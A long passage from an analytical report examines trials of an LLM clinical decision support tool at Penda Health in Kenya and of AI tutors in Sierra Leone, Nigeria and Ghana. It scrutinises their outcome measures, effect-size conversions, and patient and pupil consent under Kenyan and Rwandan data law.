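Another author, Alastair Denniston, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, which leaves little room for better decisions to improve measured outcomes. The tool could plausibly have helped patients without the trial detecting it, but one would also expect this result if tidier notes and plans made no difference to patients.

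Reviewers in the trial linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. That is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size would probably miss rare ones.

The 2025 study included two deaths that the tool's advice might have prevented. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The software was running in the background and issued several red alerts about the heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. An infant with low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool, and its alerts recommended oxygen, but early in the rollout alerts did not always appear on the screen. Two cases are too few to establish how often the tool saves lives, but they explain why Penda's managers were keen for clinicians to see the alerts and act on them.

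### Better notes, equally satisfied patients

The same panel of family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. Clinicians with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), their treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of their notes (1.68). All three differences were clearly statistically significant.

Results for particular conditions were less encouraging. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other group, and the panel considered the treatment proper in only 42% and 46% of cases, respectively. The trial also found no clear difference in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in referrals of malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, but if treatment plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, one might have expected these results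 to show it more clearly.

The 826 patients who answered a survey straight after their visit were equally satisfied with or without the tool, typically giving 4 out of 5. They did not know which group they were in. About 95% thought the consultation was the right length, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, however, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit and those without it spent 13.0, so it remains unclear how much time the tool takes.

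The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group (interval $0.04 to $0.25), apparently because clinicians chose cheaper ones. If both figures held for Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the saving would be:

400,000 × ($0.15 − $0.04) = $44,000

This leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. The antibiotic result also came from an unplanned analysis of several types of medicine, so the apparent saving is more likely to be due to chance. And a cheaper prescription might mainly benefit a patient or an insurer, while Penda pays for the model. In the 2025 study, patients paid cash for about 44% of visits and insurers covered the rest.

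### Whose judgement prevailed?

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, or 92% in all. They rated it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and were neutral about the other 40.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Even if all 232 outright rejections were among the unjustified decisions, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in the other 484.

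The clinician had the final say during the visit, but the published assessment used the panel's judgement. The panel members had more training, with 10 to 16 years of practice each, but they worked from the records. The clinician had examined the patient and may have known that the pharmacy had run out of a drug or that the family could not pay for a test. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who could not keep tablets down, even when this was in the notes. Another reported a red alert for giving a single immediate dose.

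Doctors also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When two of the 2025 raters read the same notes, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether there was an error. The panel's 716 verdicts are good evidence that clinicians ignored a lot of useful advice, but they don't establish that 716 patients received the wrong care.

Clinicians may also follow the wrong advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to use AI Consult. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and some or all of it reached the final notes in 67 of them (58%). The reviewers found no patient who had come to harm as a result. They also found that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

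Much of this gap could arise simply because clinicians changed nothing. A later audit of the most serious cases found that the tool had mostly failed to correct a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as following the advice when it was harmful and ignoring it when it was good. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that these clinicians, like users of the friendly chatbot in Rajasthan, were better at following advice than at checking it.

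Some of the tool's errors came from assumptions that did not fit Kenyan practice. It expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians can easily spot such mistakes, but they may then trust the next alert less. Staff told Obong’o and colleagues that they had less confidence in the tool when it mentioned drugs and tests that were unavailable.

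### Who chose the outcomes, and what patients might have chosen

Researchers from PATH, Penda, and Kenyan and British institutions designed the trial. Two of the Penda authors hold stock options in the company. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, had a role in its design or analysis. The article credits local researchers and clinicians with shaping the study but does not mention patients doing so.

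At the launch, PATH (2025) said it hoped for fewer wrong or missed diagnoses, fewer unnecessary repeat visits and treatment plans that follow guidelines. Patients presumably want the first two as well. Following guidelines matters to them mainly if it makes them healthier or saves them money.

"Treatment failure" combines all of these with much graver events and counts them equally, so a man who comes back because his cough has not cleared up counts as much as a man who dies. Researchers combine outcomes because deaths are too rare to study alone, but few patients would consider the two equal. Two doctors, rather than the patients, decided whether treatment had failed. They used patients' accounts by telephone to judge whether what had happened met the definition and was related to the original illness.

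Patients might instead have chosen to measure how soon they could return to work, how long they queued, what the whole visit cost, or whether they understood what was wrong. The satisfaction survey covered part of this by asking whether the clinician had dealt with their concerns and explained the next steps. A person with diabetes might care most about her blood sugar six months later, which a 14-day trial can't show. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that he was most excited about AI's potential to widen access to care, but the trial did not measure access.

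What patients want can also conflict with what doctors consider good care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients felt better served when they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the explanation is right, the mother of the toddler with diarrhoea might have preferred to leave with the metronidazole.

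A trial judged only by whether patients go elsewhere for care could therefore penalise a tool for preventing needless antibiotic use. Antibiotics can have side effects, and overuse breeds resistant infections that affect other people, so doctors have good reason to insist on an outcome that patients might not choose. That argument does not apply to queues, bills or days off work. Patients know more about these than a panel of doctors does, and they could have been measured alongside the medical outcomes.

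### Other trials, other judges

Trials elsewhere have used different judges. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an LLM at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving the model's comments. On-site doctors assessed the plans without knowing which had the model's help, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

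This design avoids a weakness of both Penda studies. According to a trial registration reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Can Feedback From a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, apparently for the same project, the doctors examined patients independently and made all final treatment decisions. A doctor who has seen the patient is less likely to mistake a fuller note for a better diagnosis, and laboratory results do not depend on anyone's preferences about writing. The arrangement also protects patients from bad advice. But the health workers' plans did not determine treatment, so the study cannot show what would happen to patients in a clinic that had no doctor and relied on those plans.

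PATH's *Large language models for health equity* describes two more trials in the same programme as the Kenyan one. In one, rural health workers in Nigeria use a voice assistant by telephone. The other is the Rwandan trial that records community health workers' visits, and it mainly measures whether their decisions to refer patients match the consensus of an expert panel. This is a sensible measure because these workers' most important decision is often whether to send someone to a clinic. But experts again define success, and a patient may also want to know whether she can afford the journey.

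Other studies, like the trial of PreA in China, do not show whether patients' health improved. Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) studied a tool for long-term illnesses in Kiambu County, next to Nairobi, in *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*. They found that clinicians welcomed the tool and that the main obstacle was fitting it into work that still used paper records. The study could help a ministry judge whether staff are likely to accept such a tool, but not whether it would improve patients' health.

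Penda is an unusually favourable place for such a tool. It has used electronic records since 2017, and it has regular audits of care and on-site laboratories and pharmacies. A clinic with weaker care has more errors for an AI to catch, but a red alert recommending a blood test will not help much if the clinic has no laboratory.

### What a newer model would change

The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models have come out since. A newer model would probably give fewer unsafe alerts, and it might misread fewer local abbreviations and catch problems that GPT-4o missed. The review of red alerts could not count those missed problems because it covered only cases in which the tool had raised an alarm. In the 2025 study, for example, AI Consult gave no useful feedback when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

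However, the most capable model may not suit Penda, which chose GPT-4o partly for speed. The software answered in under three seconds on average. A model that reasons for longer may give better advice, but the clinician may have moved on by the time it answers.

Better advice would also do little to close the largest gap in the trial, between the advice clinicians received and the advice they followed. The panel already considered 92% of the red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed about 20%. More accurate alerts might slowly earn more trust, but Penda got its quickest improvement by fixing delays and coaching staff. Treatment failure would still be uncommon with a newer model, so a trial would still need a very large number of patients to detect a modest benefit. It would also be harder to find a comparison group at Penda if, as Korom's remark about the standard of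 care suggests, Penda no longer wants its clinicians to work without AI Consult.

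## Did the AI tutors help learners, and which ones?

The trials of AI tutors found clearer benefits for pupils than Penda's studies did for patients. In Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana, pupils who used an AI tutor did better on later tests than those who did not. But in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the pupils who were already ahead gained most. None of the three trials shows how much of the gain came from the AI itself.

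### Eight weeks of maths in Port Loko

Google ran the Sierra Leone trial with Fab AI, which describes itself as working "for those learning the least". The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools between October and December 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms within each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that asks questions, in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons in all four, so extra maths periods cannot explain the result.

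Each Gemini lesson began with the teacher checking what pupils already knew, moved on to the pair work and class discussion described in the opening scene, and ended with a summary. Teachers, including those who later taught only comparison classes, trained for one day. The charity EducAid also stationed a monitor at each school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. An ordinary school would have to arrange this support itself.

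Google reports a gain of 0.258 SD, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google ran this trial of its own tool, so it matters that an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics from the trial period, and the rest covered broader or earlier material.

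The result is still fragile because it depends on adjusting for starting scores. Pupils in the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind the others, and without the adjustment, the gain is 0.216 SD, with an interval that includes zero. This adjustment is standard practice, so 0.258 SD is the better estimate. The true effect may also be larger than either figure, because many teachers taught both kinds of class and could have carried ideas from one to the other. One teacher also gave a comparison class extra lessons outside school hours.

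A model update moved pupils from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. Google allowed the update because any school using the app would have received it.

About 69% of the pupils in Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use that Google asked for. Ghahramani contrasts this with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software, but these pupils were in timetabled lessons, and Google counted their hours from attendance records. The 69% therefore mainly shows that teachers held the lessons and pupils attended. That is impressive in schools where nine teachers complained about the internet or power supply, but it is weak evidence of how much pupils would use Gemini by choice.

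### The pupils who were already ahead

In Google's analysis by starting score, a pupil with an average score gained 0.250 SD. The gain rose by 0.195 SD for each SD that a pupil started above the average, and fell by the same amount for each SD below it:

- **One SD above average:** 0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445 SD.
- **One SD below average:** 0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 SD.

The stronger pupil therefore gained about eight times as much. The interval for the 0.195 estimate runs from 0.074 to 0.315, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. Google acknowledges the pattern.

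Google reports another result only in an appendix. The estimated gain was 0.351 SD in grade 8, but in grade 7, the first year of junior secondary school, pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the others, by 0.078 SD. The grade 7 difference is statistically significant by the usual methods, but those methods tend to overstate certainty when there are as few classrooms as the 16 here. The safest conclusion is that Google found no benefit for grade 7.

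The missing grade 7 classes matter too. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of trials in economics, the researchers had planned to include 81 classes, 44 of them in grade 7. They ended up with 48, of which 16 were in grade 7. The minimum age of 13 probably explains most of the change, since 28 of the 33 lost classes were in the younger grade. If the estimated effects for each grade had held in all 81 classes, the average gain would have been:

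(44 × −0.078 + 37 × 0.351) ÷ 81 = 0.12 SD

This figure is rough because the estimates for each grade are imprecise and the younger pupils might have responded differently. But a ministry that wants a tutor for all its junior secondary pupils should not assume a gain of 0.258.

Teachers mostly blamed reading for the smaller gains of weaker pupils. Eleven of the 16 to 20 teachers in Google's focus groups said that pupils had trouble reading or writing the messages. Yet pupils with the lowest scores on an English reading test gained about as much from Gemini as the others. A partner may have read the screen aloud, or so many pupils may have read poorly that the test could not separate them well. Gaps in maths may matter more, because a pupil who cannot multiply will get little from a guiding question about fractions. One teacher said that some pupils did not know their times tables.

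Some older programs had the opposite pattern. *How is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026), a review for the research partnership EdTech Hub, describes Mindspark, an Indian program that works out each pupil's level and sets exercises to match. Mindspark raised maths scores by 0.36 SD in four and a half months. Its relative benefit was greatest for the weakest pupils, who were making almost no progress in ordinary schools. Chimple, a maths game for young children in India, also helped the lowest scorers most. Both programs adapt to a child's level, whereas the lessons in Port Loko started from the topic the class was studying, and that difference may matter more than how capable the model is.

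The usual argument for AI tutors in poor countries is that schools there are failing many pupils. A tutor that mainly helps the strongest pupils fits that argument poorly. If the alternative is ordinary lessons, its defenders can fairly reply that weaker pupils apparently lost nothing and that withholding the tutor would help nobody. But the tutor also took up devices, staff and half of the maths periods, which a school could use in other ways.

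Andersen, Graffy and colleagues (2026) tested a teaching programme in low-fee private schools in Ghana. It raised scores by 0.5 SD in nine months, with larger gains for weaker pupils. The programme's developers use generative AI to write lesson plans faster, so AI can help pupils who never talk to a chatbot. The two trials differ too much in their schools, tests and lengths to compare their gains directly. Still, a ministry that cares most about the weakest pupils has good reason to test such a programme against a tutor before paying for tablets.

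Google expects that better models alone will not close the gap, and it plans to work on lesson design, motivation and reading.

### English after school in Benin City

In June and July 2024, a World Bank trial in Nigeria gave first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, extra English lessons after school. In twelve 90-minute sessions, pairs of pupils shared a computer and practised with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They began with a prompt from the teacher and then talked freely with the chatbot.

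*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.31 SD on the final test. That test also had questions on digital skills and AI, which the tutored pupils had learned about in their sessions. The gain in English alone was about 0.23 SD. Perhaps the best evidence is that pupils offered the programme scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

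These gains are harder to interpret because the comparison pupils had no after-school programme, while the tutored pupils got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because human tutoring does little in large groups. Adam and Lester are less sure. A comparison group that spent the same hours on ordinary English exercises would have settled the question.

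The second is that only pupils who signed up could take part, and 52% of those eligible did. Their earlier exam results were not consistently better or worse than the others', but these pupils may have been keener.

Many pupils also missed the final test. Of the 657 pupils offered the programme, 422 (64%) took the test, compared with 337 of the 671 others (50%). If weaker or less motivated pupils were more likely to stay away in one group than in the other, the comparison would be unfair. De Simone and colleagues estimated that, allowing for this, the overall gain was between 0.26 and 0.33 SD, which is reassuring. Leaving out one large school changes the result more, reducing the gain to 0.156 SD, which is not significant at the 5% level.

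As in Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more. An average pupil gained 0.31 SD, and each additional SD in earlier exam scores added 0.15 SD to the gain. That implies a gain of about 0.46 SD for a pupil one SD above average and 0.16 SD for a pupil one SD below. Pupils from better-off homes also gained more, possibly because some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before.

Girls seemed to gain about 0.38 SD, while boys seemed to gain nothing. Nairametrics' *Why Nigerian universities are grading AI in the classroom all wrong* (2026) reported that the girls had caught up with the boys. De Simone and colleagues are more cautious because the sample included a girls-only school that had been doing worse than the rest, so the apparent gender difference may partly be a difference between schools. In Sierra Leone, the gains for girls and boys did not clearly differ.

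### An earlier tutor in Ghana, and slower gains in Tennessee

Rori is a maths tutor on WhatsApp made by Rising Academies, a network of schools. It works on cheap phones and has more than 500 short lessons, with hints and worked solutions. Language models help it interpret what pupils type. In 2023, the network tested Rori in 11 of its own schools in Ghana. Pupils in five schools used it for an hour a week during study periods, while pupils in the other six did not.

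*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 0.36 SD for about $5 per pupil. Between February and August, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1. But the researchers assigned whole schools to each group and then analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately, which makes the result look much more certain than it is. With five schools in a group, one excellent head teacher could noticeably raise the group's average score. About 30% of the Rori group and 20% of the others missed the second test, and those pupils had generally scored lower on the first.

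Rising Academies and its partners have since tried Rori in other schools. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a pilot in 24 schools, including government ones. A larger trial will follow in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* reports that the pilot showed the approach was feasible, but gives no figure for learning. The larger trial should show whether the gain depended on the network's own schools.

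Longer trials in richer places have found much less benefit. In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some pupils practised maths with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach them without giving answers. They report gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without the AI. According to LA School Report, pupils consulted Khanmigo after only 17% of their mistakes. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), American primary pupils were left to use an AI reading tutor by themselves. Nearly half never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

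Port Loko's pupils may have gained more because their teachers built whole lessons around the tutor, or because their ordinary lessons taught them less. Large gains over eight weeks may shrink over two years, once the novelty has gone.

AI tutors can also harm learning. Adam and Lester cite an experiment in which pupils who had practised with GPT-4 did 17% worse once they lost access to it than pupils who had never had it. De Simone and colleagues note that prompts designed to protect learning gave better results in that experiment. The pupils in Benin City took their final test on paper without Copilot, so their measured gain already reflects any such harm.

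### How a quarter of an SD became a year and a half of school

Ghahramani describes the gain in Sierra Leone as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* similarly claims "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks" for Benin City. Nairametrics repeated that claim in June 2026.

Such figures come from a simple division. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the method to a World Bank estimate that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year. Dividing Google's gain by these numbers gives its range:

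0.258 ÷ 0.21 = 1.2 years, and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 = 1.7 years

The division looks much less sensible when applied to the trial's other results.

| Pupils in Port Loko | Change in SD | Converted to schooling |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.258 | 1.2 to 1.7 years gained |
| One SD above average at the start | +0.445 | 2.1 to 3.0 years gained |
| One SD below average at the start | +0.055 | 3 to 4 months gained |
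| Grade 8 | +0.351 | 1.7 to 2.3 years gained |
| Grade 7 | −0.078 | 4 to 6 months lost |

The claim that a few hours of Gemini a month added a year and a half to a child's schooling rests on the same arithmetic as the implausible claim that it wiped out half a year. Converting the ends of Google's confidence interval gives a gain of anywhere from about six weeks to more than three years.

The numbers are large mainly because they are calculated by dividing by the small amount pupils normally gain in a year. In a country where pupils gain 0.4 SD a year, the same gain would count as less than eight months. The conversion therefore makes a programme look most impressive where ordinary schooling achieves least. It also makes it sound as if pupils who gain "1.5 years" in eight weeks have covered the next year and a half of the syllabus, when they have actually moved up about ten places in a group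 of 100.

The World Bank's estimate of "nearly two years" is also based on the score that includes the questions about AI. For English alone, De Simone and colleagues calculate 1.5 years. They predict that a full school year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that each extra session helps as much as the one before. A gain of 2.2 SD would put an average pupil ahead of about 98% of pupils, and the results from Tennessee give little reason to expect that.

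The conversion gives ministers with fixed budgets, few of whom think in SDs, a way to compare a tutor with textbooks or teacher training. But reporting the gain in SDs, with its interval and the cost per pupil, would allow the same comparison without the false impression.

### What teachers controlled

Teachers in Port Loko set the objective and the first prompt, and decided which pupils sat together. Nine described pairing a strong pupil with a weaker one. Google kept Guided Learning switched on in every pupil's account, and after the first prompt, the conversation depended largely on the pair's messages and Gemini's replies. In Benin City, the World Bank's team supplied the opening prompts, which used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria, and teachers supervised but did not give lessons. Some of those teachers chose on their own to let comparison pupils into the sessions.

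Most of the complaints in Google's focus groups were about the part of the lesson teachers did not control. Five teachers found that tablets in the same room showed different questions, which made it hard to help the whole class at once. Three said Gemini's replies were too long for weak readers, and two asked for audio. Two said the sessions put them behind on their schemes of work. One had to explain to puzzled pupils that "Exactly!" was praise, because in that school the class claps for a correct answer.

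Another teacher described pupils whose tablets had moved from arithmetic to angles. The teacher told them to go back and retype the topic so that everyone would learn the same thing. This is reasonable with a class of nearly 40 and a syllabus to finish, but a tutor that adapts to each child will teach children different things, which may be what the weakest pupils need. Giving teachers more control could therefore make the tutor less useful to some pupils. One compromise would be to let the teacher set the topic and let the tutor return to earlier material that the topic depends on, such as times tables before fractions.

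Adam and Lester worry that software that decides what pupils do next shifts authority from teachers to developers, who are harder to hold to account. The teachers in Port Loko seemed more concerned with getting more access. They asked for Gemini in other classes and subjects, and four wanted colleagues to have it too. Twelve said they had learned from it themselves, including one who found out that the zero in a column of figures is called a placeholder. But they were speaking to the project's own researchers and hoped the project would continue, so they had reasons to be polite.

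### Whose aims the tests expressed

Sierra Leone's test followed the national maths curriculum, so it measured what the government wants pupils to know. Benin City's test covered the Nigerian English curriculum and knowledge of AI, a subject the programme's designers added. Rori's test used an international framework of maths standards, and the plan for the later pilot was to use questions from TIMSS, a test that compares pupils across countries.

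The value-for-money calculations reflect employers' interests because they measure the benefit of English in wages. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the gain in English would raise a pupil's future wages by 14%, worth $7,767 to $12,517 over a working life. They lacked suitable Nigerian data on how test scores affect pay, so they used Kenyan data, and they assumed that the benefit of six weeks' tutoring would last for 40 years. A school cannot know whether the benefit will last that long, and a pupil might value English for reasons other than pay.

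Parents gave consent in both Port Loko and Benin City, but neither trial's report mentions asking them what they hoped their children would learn. Many probably care about exam results, and the closest measure of those is the Benin City schools' own exam, where the gain was 0.21 SD, or 0.13 SD after correcting for pupils who missed the exam. None of the three trials followed pupils through to a national exam.

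The evidence of what pupils wanted is mostly indirect. Their teachers in Port Loko said that pupils rushed to class, and one recalled them asking to "go and play with the lab". They may have liked maths, Gemini or just computers, which few of them had used. Pupils were mainly looking for answers in 25% of their exchanges with Gemini in the first week and 6% in the last. Ghahramani takes this drop as a sign that they wanted to understand, but they may equally have learned that asking for answers was a waste of time because Guided Learning seldom gives them. Teachers also wrote the opening prompts, and a Google model classified the exchanges.

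In Benin City, 48% of the eligible pupils did not sign up for free tutoring. De Simone and colleagues have no information about these pupils' homes or their reasons for not signing up. Some may have had work or chores after school or a long way to travel, and others may not have wanted another English lesson that day. Moving the sessions into school hours would remove some of these obstacles but would also take away the pupils' chance to decline.

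## Who consents, and to what?

A pupil in Benin City could refuse the AI tutor by going home after school, but a patient at Penda Health had no equally simple way to refuse AI Consult, because the software ran inside the clinic's record system. She could decline to take part in research on it, but her clinician would probably still have used it.

"Consent" can mean four different agreements here:

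- A person agrees to be studied, for example by letting researchers phone her two weeks after a visit.
- A person agrees to care or teaching that an AI system influences.
- A person agrees to let others use data about her, such as a clinician's notes or a pupil's chats.
- A government agrees to a project on behalf of its people.

Someone can want an AI tool's help without wanting to share data or take part in research. A mother might be glad to have software check her baby's prescription but not want a foreign company to receive the notes, or she might accept both but have no time for researchers' phone calls.

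None of these agreements means much unless it meets four conditions. The person needs the relevant information, and she has to understand it. She needs a real alternative, so that she can refuse without losing the treatment or the lesson. She must also be able to change her mind later. A signed form is decent evidence that someone gave her the information, but weak evidence that the other three conditions were met.

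### What the studies asked

| Study | Being studied | AI in care or lessons | Use of data | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's study, January to April 2025 | No separate request | No separate request described | Clinic's general form | Health ministry, Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County approved it |
| Penda trial, April to July 2025 | Written consent | Patients heard about the AI when invited to join | Part of the trial's consent process | Two counties and the national research commission authorised it |
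| Port Loko schools | Consent from parents and teachers, assent from pupils | Part of the same trial | Google recorded all chats and removed identifying details | Education ministry authorised it |
| Rwandan benchmark | Health workers volunteered | No effect on care | No consent from patients described | Head of the national programme recommended the workers |
| Rwandan recordings of visits | Written consent | No effect on care | Written consent to recording | National ethics committee approved it |

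Penda's two studies were four days apart. They covered nearly the same clinics and software, and the same ethics committee, at the charity Amref Health Africa, approved both. Yet researchers asked each patient for written consent only in the trial. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda was already giving the tool to half its clinicians before the earlier study. The committee reasoned that this study did not change anyone's care and used only routine records without patients' identities. By this reasoning, a clinic can introduce an AI tool without asking patients, even though researchers may need their consent to study it.

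The earlier study relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on de-identified records. Patients agreed to the form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits, and the researchers left the other 11,664, or 22%, out of their analysis. But Penda designed AI Consult to check every visit, so the model probably received notes from many of those visits too.

The model also received notes on patients in the comparison group, but their clinicians never saw its replies. These patients, including the young adult with chest pain who later died, supplied data for a tool that could not help them that day. A patient asked to consent to this would want to know whether anyone would read a warning from the model about her.

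In the trial, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, or about 3%. Agweyu and colleagues counted patients unwilling to take follow-up calls as ineligible, so the share of reluctant patients was somewhat higher. Research assistants explained the study to patients before the consultation. For children aged 12 or over, a guardian gave consent and the child gave assent. Eleven people later withdrew.

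The assistants told patients that a tool using AI would help clinicians during consultations. But patients did not learn whether their own clinician had the tool, and they never saw its screen. They could therefore agree to AI-assisted care in general without getting a chance to question a particular piece of advice.

The researchers also excluded 570 visits in which the patient had consented but the clinical officer had not. Agweyu and colleagues attribute such deviations to shift changes, patients' preferences and the workings of a busy clinic, so some of the officers may never have been asked for consent, rather than refusing it.

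The researchers plan to place de-identified notes and the model's replies in a public repository within a year of publication. Withdrawing will then become harder, because a patient who changes her mind cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

In Port Loko, Google obtained consent from parents and teachers, and assent from pupils, before the trial began. It then recorded 7,421 conversations containing 113,344 messages and used software to remove personal details. Because two pupils shared each device, granting a pupil's request to delete her chats would also have deleted her partner's.

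Rwanda's National Ethics Committee exempted the benchmark of health workers' questions from review, and a committee at PATH decided it was not research on human subjects. Each question had to describe a patient, so some probably describe real neighbours who did not know about the project, although Rutunda and colleagues describe the questions as typical cases. The risk to any one neighbour is small because the questions were not meant to identify anyone.

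It is less clear how free the workers themselves were to refuse. Participation was voluntary, but the researchers recruited people recommended by Emery Hezagira, who runs the national community health programme and is one of the study's authors. A worker may find it hard to turn down an invitation from the head of her programme. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* later reused answers to 5,422 of the questions, again under an exemption.

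A later Rwandan study has stricter rules because it records real visits. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), the researchers picked health workers at random from a list, and research assistants asked for their consent in person. The workers then explained the study to each patient and sought written consent on forms in Kinyarwanda. A refusal did not affect care, and neither did the AI, because it only analysed transcripts afterwards. The recordings stay on a server in Kigali, and the protocol rules out sharing data with AI developers. The model is OpenAI's GPT-4, so keeping that promise depends on the "secure, controlled environment" in which the researchers run it.

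Even here, the patient's own health worker asks for consent, and she needs about ten recordings for the study. Afterwards, she also asks how comfortable the patient felt being recorded. A patient who will need her help again next month may agree to the recording and then answer "very comfortable". A research assistant whom the patient will never meet again would probably get franker answers, but would also bring a stranger into the visit.

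### When the consent forms are gone

A trial of an AI tool includes people whose job is to notice harm. In the Penda trial, assistants phoned patients afterwards, and an independent safety board could recommend stopping the trial. The clinic can keep the software when a trial ends, but the people monitoring for harm leave.

No device regulator takes their place at Penda, because Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. A patient's clearest legal protection in routine use is therefore data protection law, which covers what happens to her notes much more than the quality of the advice.

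Kenya Law's official text of the *Data Protection Act* (2019) classes health status as sensitive data. Down To Earth's *How Kenya’s new personal data protection law could affect researchers* gives the standard for consent as "express, explicit, unequivocal, free, specific and informed". Consent is hard to call specific when a single signature at reception covers treatment, research and software suppliers.

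Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using data. PwC's *Enforcement, audits, and trust-based regional alignment* reports that Kenyan guidance for health care separates medical consent from consent as a basis for processing data. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to every use of the result, but the clinic may have a lawful reason, such as treating her, to process it without asking again.

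The rules become stricter when health data leave Kenya. An opinion piece in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, lists several grounds for sending ordinary personal data abroad, including international cooperation on health and emergencies in which the person cannot consent. For sensitive data, the Act requires the person's consent and confirmation that proper safeguards are in place.

Whether this applies to a tool like AI Consult depends on what remains after Penda removes names, contact details and identity numbers. If nobody could work out who the patient is, the notes are no longer personal data. But suppose a clinic serves 10,000 people and a note describes a 34-year-old woman with HIV who had twins in March. There may be 70 women of that age in the area, and probably only one of them had twins that month, so a neighbour could recognise her even with her name removed.

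Kenya's regulator has become more active. Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026) reports that the regulator has handled more than 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, across all kinds of business. Yet patients can complain only about uses of their data that they know about. Transform Health Kenya (2026) tries to help with an August guide that explains patients' rights and reprints the Data Protection Act and the Digital Health Act of 2023.

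Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data in the country unless the supervising authority allows otherwise, which fits the decision to store the recordings in Kigali. It also requires a parent's consent to process the data of a child under 16. The researchers went further and sought a guardian's consent for everyone under 18.

International guidance covers more of the problem but is not binding. The World Health Organization's 2021 principles on AI for health include informed consent. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include many current chatbots, recommends that independent auditors assess widely used systems after release and publish their findings. These audits would help patients who cannot judge the software themselves. In its guidance on AI and children, revised in December 2025, UNICEF asks governments and companies to put children's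 best interests first and protect their data, so a parent's consent alone would not excuse an AI tutor that harmed a child's learning.

### Where consent is hardest

If the next clinic is a three-hour walk away, a patient has little choice but to sign the consent form she is given. She has to be able to refuse the AI tool and still see the clinician, with the software off. This is a small technical change, since Penda could already switch alerts off for individual clinicians.

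Some doctors would find even that excessive, because patients do not consent to each textbook a clinician consults, and someone who refuses a safety check may get worse care. The textbook comparison works for the advice, which the clinician can ignore, but not for the data, since a textbook does not receive the patient's notes. A clinic could reasonably tell every patient about the advice and ask permission for any use of the notes beyond the patient's own care.

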